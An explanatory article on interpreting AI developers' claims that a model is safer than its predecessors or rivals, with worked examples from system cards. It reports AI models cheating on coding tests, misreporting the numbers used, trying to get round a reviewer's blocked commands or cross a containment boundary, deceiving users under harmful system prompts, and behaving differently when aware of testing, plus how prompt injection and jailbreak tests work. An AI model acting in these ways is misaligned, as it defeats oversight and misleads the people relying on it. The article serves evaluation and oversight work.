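# Comparing a Model with Its Rivals and with Its Predecessors in Claims That It Is Safer

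## What a claim that a model is safer consists of

A comparative safety claim states that one AI model behaves more safely than another. AI developers make such claims mostly when they release a model, usually a large language model, which writes text and, given the right tools, can also browse the web, run code and send emails. The developer may compare the new model with its own older models, with competitors' models, or with both. When a claim makes both comparisons, the evidence for one can be much better than the evidence for the other.

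### What developers publish, and for whom

Companies usually announce a new model on a web page aimed at customers. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5*, published in November 2025, consists mainly of benchmark scores, prices, product news and praise from firms that tried the model early. It covers safety in two short paragraphs and two charts.

The detail is in the system card (some companies call it a model card), which a developer publishes with a release to give test results, safeguards and limits. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 runs to about 150 pages. A risk report covers a company's models together and gives an argument about how dangerous they are. Anthropic has committed to one every three to six months, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis of the company's safety policy by the research institute GovAI. Each report has to assess both overall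 risk and marginal risk, the risk a model adds relative to a chosen baseline. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) sets out its argument in numbered claims, one of which is that expected harm from known misalignment is low, and has a section on how the argument could fail.

Other developers publish different documents. According to VentureBeat's comparison, OpenAI also publishes a system card, Google publishes a model card and a separate report under its Frontier Safety Framework, and Meta publishes no card for closed models. The headline figures also have different units. For one common kind of attack, Anthropic reports how often the attack succeeds, OpenAI reports a robustness score on which higher is better, and Google has published no figure.

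*When an Evaluation Becomes a Claim* (Samadi, 2026) lists researchers, regulators, journalists, business customers and civil-society groups among the possible readers of these documents. Most of them will presumably see the announcement's sentence on safety but not page 76 of the card.

### What the safety tests measure

The oldest kind of test measures how often a model declines harmful requests. Testers usually add harmless requests on sensitive subjects, since a model that refused everything would otherwise get a perfect score. Claude Opus 4.5 gave a harmless reply to 99.78% of the harmful requests, compared with 99.14% for Claude Opus 4.1, but it also refused 0.23% of the harmless ones, up from 0.13%.

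Two other tests involve an attacker. In a jailbreak, the user writes a prompt meant to bypass the model's safety training. In a prompt injection, a third party hides an instruction in a web page, email or file that the model reads while working for somebody else. Testers report an attack success rate, which is either the share of attacks that produce the harmful behaviour or the share of scenarios in which at least one of a stated number of attempts does. The two rates can differ greatly for the same model.

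Honesty tests measure whether a model gets facts wrong and whether it goes along with things it knows to be false. In one of Anthropic's, testers ask the model directly whether an invented scientific concept exists, then ask a second question that assumes it does. The model counts as dishonest only if it rejects the concept when asked directly but goes along with it when answering the second question.

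Tests for misaligned behaviour mostly concern agents, models that use tools on a user's behalf. Anthropic has one model, the auditor, play the user and invent the tool results, starting from one of several hundred written scenarios. Another model, the judge, then reads the transcript and scores the tested model's behaviour for deception, sabotage, help with misuse and so on. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is in a test, can change how it behaves. In fewer than 10% of these investigations, Opus 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test.

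### Six components and three kinds of claim

Before deciding whether to believe a claim, a reader can take it apart into six components.

1. The model and its configuration, which means the settings of the test: tools, instructions, reasoning effort and active safeguards. In a browser test by Anthropic, attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 8.0% of the time without safeguards and 1.4% with the newest ones. For the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 the figures were 13.8% and 1.9%, so the safeguards nearly closed the gap between the models. Sometimes the configuration even has its own product name: Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) presents one underlying model, sold with two levels of safeguards.
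2. The property. Refusal, resistance to attack, honesty and good behaviour as an agent are separate things, and a model can gain on one while slipping on another.
3. The test, including the judge model and the harness, which is the software that gives the model its task and tools and records what it does.
4. The baseline, the model or situation against which the developer compares the result.
5. The size of the difference, with its uncertainty. In long conversations about deadly weapons, Opus 4.5 failed 5% of the time (give or take 4 points) and Opus 4.1 failed 22% (give or take 8). On tracking and surveillance the rates were 4% and 3%, with margins of 4 and 3 points, which is no difference to speak of.
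6. The conclusion. "It refused more of these 150 malicious coding requests" and "it is safer" can both come from the same table.

Samadi's own list of what should stay visible is similar, with more weight on thresholds and on whether safeguards were active.

The baseline determines the kind of claim. A self comparison compares a model with an earlier or sibling model from the same developer, while a peer comparison compares it with models from other developers. A threshold claim is that a model meets a fixed standard, regardless of how other models perform. Anthropic made one when it determined that Opus 4.5 could not fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company, a level of capability at which its policy requires stronger precautions. None of the 18 heavy users it surveyed thought the model could do that.

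### The Claude Opus 4.5 sentence

In the announcement, Anthropic called Opus 4.5 "the most robustly aligned model we have released to date and, we suspect ...". Aligned here means, roughly, that the model behaves as its makers intend, and frontier models are the most capable ones at the time.

These two claims are about the same model and the same property. The first compares the model with its predecessors, and Anthropic stated it without a hedge. The second compares it with rival models, and Anthropic hedged it inconsistently. The alignment chapter of the system card repeats "we suspect", but the introduction uses the stronger "likely". Neither claim mentions a test or the size of a difference, so a reader has to go to the card for both.

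Three of the card's safety tests included models from other developers. One used Petri, an open-source relative of Anthropic's auditing tool. Another came from Gray Swan, a security firm that collects prompt injections and jailbreaks. The third measured political even-handedness. The table lists them alongside some of the tests that included only Claude models.

| Test | Rival models | Result for Claude Opus 4.5 |
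|---|---|---|
| Malicious requests in a coding tool, no safeguards | None | Refused 77.8%; Opus 4.1 refused 48.2% |
| Adaptive prompt injection in coding, 200 attempts, extended thinking | None | 10.0% attack success; Sonnet 4.5 had 70.0% |
| Behavioural audit, about 1,800 investigations per model | None | Misaligned behaviour more than 60% lower than Opus 4.1's |
| Impossible coding tasks, with an instruction not to cheat | None | Cheated on 35%; Sonnet 4.5 on 20%, Opus 4.1 on 45% |
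| Petri audit, 362 investigations per model | Yes | Best on the safety measures, with Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 close |
| Gray Swan attacks, one attempt | Including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro | 4.7% attack success; the two rivals had 12.6% and 12.5% |
| Political even-handedness, 1,350 prompt pairs | GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 | Similar or better |

The comparison with Anthropic's own models draws on nearly the whole system card. The tests use different methods and most of them agree, which is good evidence even though Anthropic ran the majority of them itself. Opus 4.5 looks better than Opus 4.1, the model it replaces or improves on, on almost every safety test. Its results against its siblings are more mixed. It cheated more than Sonnet 4.5 when told not to, and it did worse than Haiku 4.5 on 260 turns from real conversations in which earlier Claude models had flattered users who held odd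 beliefs. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, spent eight days looking for sabotage of safety research in an early version of Opus 4.5. It found none, and it found none in Sonnet 4.5 either. So "most robustly aligned" is an overall judgement, and a reader who cared mainly about flattery could reasonably rank the models differently.

The peer comparison rests on much less evidence. Only the Petri audit measures misaligned behaviour across developers. Anthropic ran it on a pre-final version of Opus 4.5, with an unfinished version of the tool, and reported five measures, compared with more than twenty in its main audit. On one of them, evaluation awareness, Opus 4.5 scored somewhat higher than its rivals, although fewer than 5% of transcripts showed clear speculation about a test. In the test's favour, the scores are averages from three judge models made by Anthropic, Google and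 OpenAI, so they don't depend on one company's model. Only other Anthropic models scored close to Opus 4.5, which suggests that its lead over rivals was fairly wide on this test. "We suspect" seems about right for this evidence, and "likely" is harder to defend because the comparison relies on one audit with an unfinished tool.

The political test adds little. It concerns fairness more than alignment, and its scores for rival models came from an earlier Anthropic report and covered models that Google and OpenAI had already replaced by then.

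A second sentence in the announcement, without the hedge, ranks Opus 4.5 above "any other frontier model in the industry" for resistance to prompt injection. The chart beside it has five bars, three of them for Claude models, so the only rivals it covers are GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro. According to figures transcribed by the programmer Simon Willison, attacks with one attempt per scenario succeeded against the rivals about 2.7 times as often as against Opus 4.5. With 100 attempts, the success rates were 63.0% for Opus 4.5, 87.8% for GPT-5.1 and 92.0% for Gemini 3 Pro, a ratio of about one and a half. Willison (2025), in *Claude Opus 4.5, and why evaluating new LLMs is increasingly difficult*, granted that this was a clear improvement on the competition but pointed out that attackers given ten attempts still succeeded a third of the time.

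Another problem is that Gray Swan's benchmark is a fixed collection of attacks that had already worked on several models. Right after reporting the results, Anthropic warns in the card that fixed collections can create a false sense of security, then turns to tests with attackers that adapt to the model they are attacking. Those harder tests, in coding, computer use and browsing, included only Claude models, so the comparison with rivals rests on the weaker method and only the comparison among Claude models has the support of the better one.

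Later evidence supports the claim about prompt injection. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models from nine developers, without knowing which model was which. Opus 4.5 had the lowest attack success rate, 0.5%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro the highest, 8.5%. Anthropic was one of several labs that helped sponsor the event, and Gemini 3 Pro wasn't included. The 0.5% doesn't contradict the 4.7% above, because the competition counted every attempt, including clumsy ones, while Gray Swan had picked attacks that had worked before. The results are decent evidence for a comparison with peers on prompt injection, but they have no bearing on deception or sabotage, which the "best-aligned" claim also covers.

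### Wordings that hide the baseline

"Our safest model" compares a model only with the developer's earlier ones, though the superlative makes the claim sound broader. In July 2026 Boris Cherny of Anthropic called Claude Opus 5 "our least prompt injectable model yet", in a post that Willison (2026) quoted. That claim doesn't compare Opus 5 with GPT or Gemini. Google likewise described Gemini 3 as its most secure model yet, and according to VentureBeat it published only relative improvements, so readers can't tell whether attacks used to succeed half the time or one time in a hundred.

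Calling a model "the safest model" compares it with every rival. No developer tests every rival, so the evidence always covers only some of them. "Safer" alone could mean safer than the model's predecessor, a rival, or the same model with its safeguards off. In the Opus 4.5 announcement's phrase "our trend towards safer and more secure models", only "our trend" indicates that the baseline is earlier Claude models.

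Saying a model is safer "than any other model we tested" is careful only if the list of models is next to the claim. The system card describes Opus 4.5 as the "top performer among the models tested" at rejecting malicious requests in Anthropic's coding tool, but all four models tested were Claude models. The card's political section says Opus 4.5 scored above "all other recent models" on even-handedness. The next sentence introduces GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 separately, so "all other recent models" must have meant only Anthropic's.

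Clearer wording doesn't take more space. In the card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic put the model's behaviour at roughly the level of Claude Opus 4.8, slightly behind Claude Mythos Preview and ahead of all other earlier Claude models. It made the comparison with other developers in a separate sentence, though unfortunately without naming the rivals. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 states even more bluntly that the model poses "very low alignment risk, though higher than for previous Sonnet models".

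## Which comparison supports which conclusion

Readers use safety comparisons to answer different questions, and each question needs its own baseline. A company that already pays for a model is deciding whether to upgrade, and a new customer is choosing a vendor. Researchers want to know whether a change in training worked, and policy analysts want to know whether the industry is improving. Developers and regulators have to decide whether a model may go on sale at all.

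| Question | Baseline to use | Baseline that doesn't help | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Should a customer upgrade? | The model the customer uses now, with the same tools and safeguards | Rival models | A new model can beat every rival and still be worse than the one it replaces |
| Which vendor should a customer choose? | The vendors' current models, all on one test | Each vendor's own earlier models | Vendors start from different levels, so the biggest improvement can still leave the worst model |
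| Did a training change work? | The same model trained without the change | The previous release, or a rival | Two releases differ in many ways at once |
| Is the industry improving? | Earlier models from many developers, on the same test | One developer's earlier model, or today's ranking | One developer isn't the industry, and somebody always comes first in a ranking |
| May the model go on sale? | A fixed standard of acceptable risk | Earlier models or rivals | All of them may be too dangerous |

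### Using the right baseline

A customer should compare products as sold, while a researcher who asks about training should compare the underlying models. The results can differ greatly. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026), which are one model with two levels of safeguards, reports a test in which an automated attacker tried prompt injections on coding tasks. The attacks succeeded 9.26% of the time against Fable 5.1 and 2.68% of the time against Claude Opus 5. But Fable 5.1 comes with a filter that passes requests about hacking to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which answered 95% of the requests in this test. Fable 5.1 answered 369 itself, and no attack on those succeeded. A customer who wants a coding agent therefore has some reason to prefer Opus 5, but a researcher can conclude very little about Fable 5.1's training from the 9.26%.

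Choosing a vendor requires a peer comparison, which a set of self comparisons can't provide. VentureBeat's table comparing developers' documents has a row called "misalignment reduction". The entry for Claude Opus 4.5 is "60% vs. Opus 4.1", and the entry for an OpenAI model is "Lower scheming than o1", an older OpenAI model. Readers can't rank the two companies from that row because it doesn't give the failure rates of the older models. For example, a 60% reduction from a failure rate of 10% leaves 4%, while a 20% reduction from 1% leaves 0.8%.

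In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran a real peer comparison, each using its internal safety tests on the other's public models (OpenAI, 2025). In the introduction to its findings, OpenAI also reports "substantial improvements" in GPT-5, which it had launched since the tests, in areas such as flattery and hallucination. That is a self comparison, but a hurried reader could easily mistake it for a result of the joint exercise. Customers mostly depend on what developers choose to publish about rivals, and the amount varies. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (July 2026) credits Anthropic with publishing more information about competitors than OpenAI or Google, but also concludes that the card understates how serious the model's safety regressions are.

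A comparison with earlier models does not show on its own that a particular change in training made a model safer. In its Transparency Hub, a website that summarises its system cards, Anthropic (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 tried to cross a containment boundary in 1.5% of test cases, and suggests that recent training changes "have had a strong effect". This is plausible, but Opus 5.5 differs from earlier models in other ways too. To isolate the effect of these changes, Anthropic would have to train a second version of the model without them, which would be expensive at full scale.

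Judging whether the industry has improved requires results for old models as well as new ones, but good benchmarks tend to leave out the old ones. Gray Swan's prompt injection benchmark reuses attacks from its competitions, and the models targeted in those competitions do worse because the attacks were tailored to them. Anthropic therefore left some older models that recent competitions had targeted out of the September card. This makes the chart fairer to the remaining models and more useful for choosing a vendor, but less useful for measuring the industry's progress.

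Other industries use fixed limits for release decisions. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, give two examples. In US aviation, the chance of a failure that prevents safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. In the UK nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and "broadly acceptable" below one in a million. Neither limit depends on how safe earlier or competing aircraft or reactors are. Estimates of AI risk are still too unreliable to settle decisions by themselves, so Koessler and colleagues recommend using risk limits to help set limits on what a model can do, and relying mainly on those capability limits for now.

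A self comparison can sometimes justify applying a threshold finding about one model to another. Anthropic found that Opus 5.5 does not reach the company's higher thresholds for weapons and for autonomy, and it drew the same conclusion about Claude Sonnet 5.5 because Sonnet 5.5 is less capable on most tests. The argument works if the weaker model is weaker at every relevant capability, but being weaker on most tests does not establish that. The small Claude Haiku 5.5, for instance, beat both Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 at predicting the properties of RNA sequences, although it struggled to design new ones. The argument also works only for capabilities, because a less capable model can still behave worse.

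### Why no claim implies another

Let *p*₀ be the failure rate of a developer's old model, *p*₁ the failure rate of its new one and *r* the failure rate of the best rival, all on the same test. The self comparison is favourable if *p*₁ < *p*₀, and the peer comparison is favourable if *p*₁ < *r*. Suppose the new model meets the safety standard if *p*₁ ≤ 0.5%. These three conditions can hold or fail in any combination, because *p*₀, *r* and 0.5% don't depend on one another. The figures below are invented.

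| Developer | Old model | New model | Best rival | Beats old model? | Beats rivals? | Meets 0.5%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4% | 3% | 2% | Yes | No | No |
| B | 1% | 2% | 5% | No | Yes | No |
| C | 0.2% | 0.4% | 0.1% | No | No | Yes |
| D | 4% | 1% | 2% | Yes | Yes | No |
| E | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.1% | Yes | No | Yes |
| F | 0.2% | 0.4% | 5% | No | Yes | Yes |
| G | 1% | 0.3% | 2% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
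| H | 1% | 3% | 2% | No | No | No |

Developer A can truthfully call its new model its safest so far, assuming the old one was its previous best, but it can't call it the safest in the field, because a rival fails less often. Developer B's new model fails much less often than any rival, but twice as often as the model it replaces. Neither developer's model meets the standard. The last three columns contain all eight combinations of yes and no, so no answer can be inferred from the other two.

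One test can support both a self comparison and a peer comparison if it includes the developer's earlier models and its rivals' models. For the Claude Sonnet 5 card (June 2026), Anthropic and Gray Swan ran a one-week contest with prizes for successful prompt injections, in which the attackers didn't know which model they were attacking. Their attempts succeeded 0.19% of the time against Sonnet 5, 1.41% against its predecessor Claude Sonnet 4.6, 3.08% against GPT-5.5 and 6.66% against Gemini 3.5 Flash. These results support the claim that Sonnet 5 resisted the attacks better than Sonnet 4.6 and the two rival models, but not that it is the most resistant model Anthropic has made. Opus 4.8 tied with it, and the contest didn't include Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had withdrawn after a US government directive on export controls.

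### Which model is the predecessor?

Anthropic sells models in several tiers, from the small Haiku through Sonnet and Opus up to Mythos and Fable, and releases them at different times. A model's "predecessor" could therefore mean the previous model in the same tier, the previous model released in any tier, or the most capable earlier model.

Whether Mythos 5.1 improved on its predecessor depends on which model counts as the predecessor. The previous model in its tier was Mythos 5, but the most recent release before it was Opus 5. Anthropic ran about 4,100 investigations per model in its automated behavioural audit and found Mythos 5.1 slightly worse than Opus 5 on overall misaligned behaviour but better than Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5. Compared with Opus 5, Mythos 5.1 helped somewhat more readily with misuse and more often accepted claims of permission that it couldn't check.

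The result supports the headline "better aligned than Mythos 5" but rules out "our best-aligned model yet" and "better aligned than our last release". "The best-aligned Mythos model" would also go too far, since Anthropic had earlier rated Mythos 5 slightly behind Claude Mythos Preview, and a gain over Mythos 5 might not close that gap. Anthropic stated the regression against Opus 5 in the card's executive summary. In the shorter Transparency Hub account, it omits the regression and says only that the model is somewhat more honest than earlier ones and hallucinates less.

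Anthropic found Sonnet 5 better aligned than Sonnet 4.6 and somewhat worse aligned than Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview. Anthropic can fairly claim that Sonnet 5 is better aligned than the previous Sonnet, but calling Sonnet 5 its best-aligned model would be false. Saying that Sonnet 5 is behind Anthropic's larger models also needs care, because Mythos 5 was missing from this comparison too. Anthropic had changed the model that conducts the audit, so the old Mythos 5 scores weren't comparable, and Mythos 5 was unavailable for retesting.

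Anthropic judged that Sonnet 5 carries more alignment risk than earlier Sonnet models, even though it behaved better in the audit. These findings are compatible, presumably because a more capable model can do more damage when it misbehaves. The audit therefore supports the claim that Sonnet 5 is better aligned, but not the claim that it poses less risk.

Some developers say which model they regard as the predecessor. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 has a table of "model progressions" that presents the GPT-5 models as successors to earlier ones. Anthropic has picked baselines from other tiers. It called Claude Opus 4.6 its "previous frontier model" when it introduced Mythos Preview. The alignment paragraph in the announcement of Mythos 5 describes the new model's misaligned behaviour as similar to that of Opus 4.8 and doesn't mention Mythos Preview, which did slightly better. None of these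 choices is wrong, but a developer with three possible predecessors will often find one that the new model beats or equals.

Comparing sibling models also assumes that they respond to being tested in much the same way. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) collected Anthropic's figures for how often a model's internal signs of awareness that it was being tested seemed to shape a choice it made during the audit. The figures were 32% of transcripts for Opus 5, 35% for Mythos 5.1, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 43% for Mythos 5.2, the version released in November. The gap between Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 is small, so it probably matters little to that comparison. Mythos 5.2 is harder to compare with either, and cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much the awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

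### Ratio and difference

If a failure rate falls from *p*₀ = 2% to *p*₁ = 1%, it has halved (*p*₁/*p*₀ = 0.5) and fallen by one percentage point (*p*₀ − *p*₁ = 1 point). A fall from 40% to 20% has the same ratio, and so does a fall from 0.02% to 0.01%. Over 10,000 requests, though, the fall from 2% prevents 100 failures, the fall from 40% prevents 2,000, and the fall from 0.02% prevents one.

The ratio of two models' failure rates is useful for judging how much of a problem a new method removed. The difference between the rates is closer to what a customer will notice, although the total harm also depends on how many people use the model and for what. Readers can calculate both the ratio and the difference if the developer publishes the two rates, but they can't calculate the difference from "half as many failures" alone.

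The choice of words matters even more when a test reports the share of safe replies. Anthropic tested single harmful requests in seven languages, without a system prompt (the standing instructions a product gives its model), and found that Mythos 5.1 replied harmlessly 94.67% of the time, compared with 97.09% for Mythos 5. This can accurately be described as a drop of 2.4 percentage points in harmless replies or as an 83% increase in the failure rate, from 2.91% to 5.33%. Giving the 83% alone would be misleading, because Anthropic's grading was deliberately strict, and many of the replies it flagged on illegal drugs discouraged their use while still giving too much practical detail.

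Upgrading from Opus 5 to Fable 5.1 would reduce failures for a person using claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer site, but increase them for a developer using the model without a system prompt. Without a system prompt, Fable 5.1 failed 5.33% of the time and Opus 5 failed 3.66%. The system prompt on claude.ai lowered those rates to 0.47% for Fable 5.1 and 1.46% for Opus 5.

A very large improvement over a predecessor can also leave a large gap between the new model and another model. Anthropic reports that on Gray Swan's benchmark, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 83.2% of the time against Claude Haiku 4.5 but only 7.1% against Haiku 5.5. The rate for Opus 5.5 was 1.0%, so attackers still succeeded about seven times as often against Haiku 5.5.

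Giving attackers more attempts changed the difference between Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 more than it changed the ratio. With one attempt, attackers succeeded 0.4% of the time against Opus 5 and 0.1% against Fable 5.1, a difference of 0.3 percentage points. With 15 attempts, the rates were 4.8% and 1.0%, a difference of 3.8 points, while the ratio stayed between four and five.

### Rank and level

A model's rank is its place in an order, and its level is how often or how badly it fails. Anthropic's behavioural audit is much better evidence about rank than about level. The judge scores nearly every transcript for every kind of misbehaviour, including kinds that were unlikely to come up, so the average score depends heavily on the mix of scenarios. Anthropic describes the scores as "valuable primarily for comparing models".

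Suppose an audit has 100 scenarios that invite fraud and 900 that don't. The old model averages 5 out of 10 for fraud in the first group, the new model averages 3, and both average 1 in the second. Their overall scores are 1.4 and 1.2, a fall of 14%. If the testers keep only 100 of the 900 other scenarios, the scores become 3 and 2, a fall of 33%. The new model scores lower both times, but the scores and the percentage are hard to interpret without knowing the proportion of scenarios that invite fraud. This is also a reason to be careful with the reduction of more than 60% that Anthropic reported for Opus 4.5.

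Ranks aren't always stable either. After the coding test in which Opus 5 did better than Fable 5.1, Gray Swan trained a stronger attacker for the same 40 scenarios. It succeeded in 90.93% of attempts against Opus 5 and 56.87% against Fable 5.1, which reversed their order. Sonnet 5 had the lowest rate of the three against both attackers, at 0.3% and then 19.47%. "More robust than Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 at coding" is thus a reasonable claim for Sonnet 5, but the rise in its own rate shows that a good rank is little guide to how often attacks succeed.

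Some rankings depend on very small differences. In a test where the models operated a computer through its screen, two attacks out of 2,800 succeeded against Fable 5.1 and five against Opus 5. Anthropic called the two models comparable, since chance could easily explain a gap that small.

### When the overall score improves and one harm gets worse

An overall score is an average, often weighted by how many prompts the testers wrote on each subject. For example, a test might have 900 prompts about fraud and 100 about biological weapons. The old model fails on 45 fraud prompts and one weapons prompt, or 4.6% overall. The new model fails on 27 fraud prompts and six weapons prompts, or 3.3% overall. The developer can report that failures fell by more than a quarter, although failures on biological weapons rose sixfold. Weighting each subject by how much harm it could cause might reverse the result,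 but someone would have to decide what those weights should be.

Sonnet 5 was better aligned overall than Sonnet 4.6, but Anthropic found it more willing to follow harmful system prompts and to deceive users when the system prompt called for it. It was also more likely to continue misbehaving after a tester inserted harmful replies into the conversation as if the model had written them. All three behaviors remained rare, but a company that lets outside businesses write the system prompts might reasonably care more about them than about the overall score.

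Mythos 5.1 did better than Mythos 5 in the audit, but Anthropic reports that it did worse in long conversations about surveillance, biological weapons and violent extremism when it had no system prompt. These results don't contradict each other, because the audit and the conversation tests use different scenarios. "Better aligned than Mythos 5" is a fair summary of the audit, but it shouldn't reassure anyone whose main concern is biological weapons.

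## Checking a comparison with the developer's previous model

In a self comparison, the developer has both models and can test them however it likes, so it should be able to compare them well. The result can still be skewed, usually in the new model's favour and often unintentionally. A reader can check a self comparison by asking these questions in order.

1. Did the developer run both models on the same items, in the same version of the test?
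2. Did both models have the same grader, harness, reasoning effort and safeguards?
3. Did the developer choose items because the old model had failed them?
4. Did the new model train on the items, or on others like them?
5. Did the new model recognise more often that it was in a test?
6. Could chance explain the difference?
7. Does the new model also refuse more harmless requests?

### Same test, same conditions

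Copying the old model's scores from its system card is cheaper than running the model again, but the test may have changed since. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a test of what a coding agent does after a second model, acting as a safety reviewer, has blocked one of its commands. GPT-5.6 Sol, the predecessor of GPT-6 Astra, tried to get round the block in 5% of runs. Less than three weeks later, OpenAI added results from a slightly updated version of the test, on which Sol's rate was 7.3% and that of its sibling, GPT-5.6 Luna, was 4.3%. Comparing Luna's new score with Sol's old one gives a gap of 0.7 percentage points, but the gap on the updated version is 3 points.

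OpenAI warns that scores from its earlier system cards are generally not comparable with current ones, because its policies, graders and datasets change. It therefore publishes new scores for older models beside those of the new one. These scores come from the latest version of each older model, which may differ from the version OpenAI first released. This makes the comparison more useful to a customer deciding whether to upgrade than as evidence of progress since the older model's launch.

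Safeguards can change a result more than the choice of model does. OpenAI tested agents in simulated workplaces for unwanted outcomes such as unauthorised purchases and leaked data. It ran the test with and without a confirmation policy, a set of instructions about when an agent must ask the user before acting. Without the policy, GPT-5.6 Luna caused an unwanted outcome 19.7% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 18.8%. With it, the rates were 7.2% and 8.0%. The models differed by less than one percentage point each time, and their order reversed. Someone who compared Luna with the policy to Sol without it would find a gap of 11.6 points, mostly because of the policy.

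Failure rates also depend on reasoning effort. In another of OpenAI's tests, the model needs a search tool that isn't available, and it fails if it doesn't report this in its final message. Astra failed 1.6% of the time at its maximum reasoning budget and 3.0% when OpenAI gave it a simulated time limit of four minutes instead. A developer could therefore nearly halve this failure rate by changing only the test settings.

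Developers should use the same grader for both models and check its mistakes equally carefully for each. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) reports tests of how well a monitoring model could detect misconduct by reading another model's written reasoning. GPT-5.4 Thinking did substantially worse than an earlier model on two groups of tests. OpenAI's staff then read samples by hand and concluded that much of the decline probably came from a mismatch between two graders. They may well be right, but if a developer reads transcripts only after bad results, the errors that remain will mostly favor the new model.

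A quick look at the transcripts isn't always enough. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes skimming runs in which a grader had marked Claude Fable 5.2 as cheating on coding tasks. The marks looked like grader errors at first, because the model's account of its solution seemed honest. On closer reading, the numbers it said it had used differed from the ones in its code.

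### Tests built from the old model's failures

Since late 2025, one of OpenAI's main tests of disallowed content has been its Production Benchmarks, a set of difficult conversations modelled on real use. OpenAI built it around cases "in which our existing models were not yet giving ideal responses". This was reasonable, because its earlier tests had become too easy to distinguish one model from the next. But conversations that were hard for the old models may be easier for a new one, even if the new one is no safer.

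Suppose two equally safe models each fail 100 of 1,000 prompts and share ten of these failures, as expected if their failures were unrelated. How they compare depends on which prompts the testers keep.

| Prompts in the test | Number | Old model fails | New model fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,000 | 10% | 10% |
| Those the old model failed | 100 | 100% | 10% |
| Those the new model failed | 100 | 10% | 100% |
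| Those either model failed | 190 | 53% | 53% |

The new model seems to have eliminated 90% of the problem when tested on the old model's failures, because its failure rate on that set is just the share of those failures that it repeats. If the two models shared 60 failures instead of ten, the new one would fail 60% of the set and still look much better than it is. Successive models from one developer probably share many failures, since they come from similar data and methods. That would make the bias smaller than in the example, but it would still favor the new model.

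Running the old model again on the selected prompts removes part of the bias. A model's answers vary from one run to the next, so some of its failures are due to chance. If all failures were due to chance, and every prompt had a 10% chance of making either model fail, the old model would fail about ten of the 100 prompts on its second run, as would the new model, and the bias would be gone. The bias remains to the extent that the old model has consistent weaknesses that the new one lacks. A new model that has replaced those weaknesses with an equal number of others will therefore still look safer on this set.

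OpenAI's fixed set of jailbreak prompts has the same bias, because attacker models wrote the prompts under instructions to break earlier GPT models. OpenAI describes the lower scores of GPT-5.5 Thinking and GPT-5.6 Sol as "expected" for this reason, and adds that they don't represent performance on real traffic. Astra's high scores are good evidence that it resists attacks aimed at its predecessors, but weaker evidence that it would resist attacks designed for Astra.

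The cleanest way to fix the comparison is to use new test items that neither model has influenced. OpenAI came close to this before it released GPT-5.4 Thinking. It took recent conversations between users and GPT-5.2 Thinking, removed identifying details, had the new model replace the last reply with its own, and labelled the results automatically. OpenAI estimated that, without any other safeguards, 99.9534% of GPT-5.4's replies would comply with its harassment policy, leaving about 47 violations per 100,000 replies. It used these estimates mainly to detect large regressions. The test isn't perfectly neutral, since GPT-5.2 wrote the earlier replies, but OpenAI didn't pick the conversations for being difficult.

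Testers can also select test cases using both models, as in the last row of the table. This makes the comparison fair, though both failure rates are still far higher than in ordinary use. For jailbreaks, it is better to have the attacker start from scratch on each model. OpenAI did this in a second jailbreak test, where attackers held long conversations with each model and adapted their strategy to its answers. Astra also did better than earlier models in this test, and that result deserves more weight than the one from the fixed set.

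Half of the fixed jailbreak prompts came from what OpenAI calls a held-out attacker, one that had not produced any of Astra's training data. This tests whether Astra's training carries over to a different attacker, but it doesn't remove the selection problem, because the prompts were still aimed at past GPT models.

A regression on a set like this is more convincing than an improvement, because the selection favours the new model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) reports several regressions. GPT-5.1 Thinking did slightly worse than GPT-5 Thinking on harassment and hateful language, and on disallowed sexual content.

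Results on a difficult test set can also differ from results in ordinary use. GPT-5.1 Thinking was slightly worse than its predecessor on the Production Benchmarks for emotional reliance, meaning unhealthy attachment to ChatGPT. In early measurements with real users it was better, and OpenAI had high statistical confidence in that result, unlike most of the others from these small trials. OpenAI explains that the benchmark's difficult conversations are close to a worst case because they are typically very long and already contain bad replies from past models. The measurements from real use are therefore a better guide to the typical user, though a reader worried about vulnerable people in very long conversations has reason to give the benchmark more weight.

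### Training against the tested failure

Developers are supposed to fix the failures they find, and they do so through training. Using the same material to measure the result causes problems, because a model can learn to handle a particular collection of attacks without becoming much better at handling others.

OpenAI tested GPT-5.4 Thinking against prompt injection with data from the same collections it had used in training. It trained on some parts of each collection and tested on another, so the test items were new to the model but similar to many it had trained on. OpenAI warns that such scores don't show how well a model resists new attacks. Even after this training, GPT-5.4 got slightly worse against attacks through function calls, the requests a model makes to other software, though it improved against attacks through email. A reader would also want to know whether the older model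 had trained on the same collections, because the comparison would favour the new model if only it had.

Using held-out attackers makes a test more independent of training, and creating the test after training makes it even more so. OpenAI built the test with the blocked commands, and a similar one about error messages and other warnings, after Astra had finished training, so Astra can't have trained on either.

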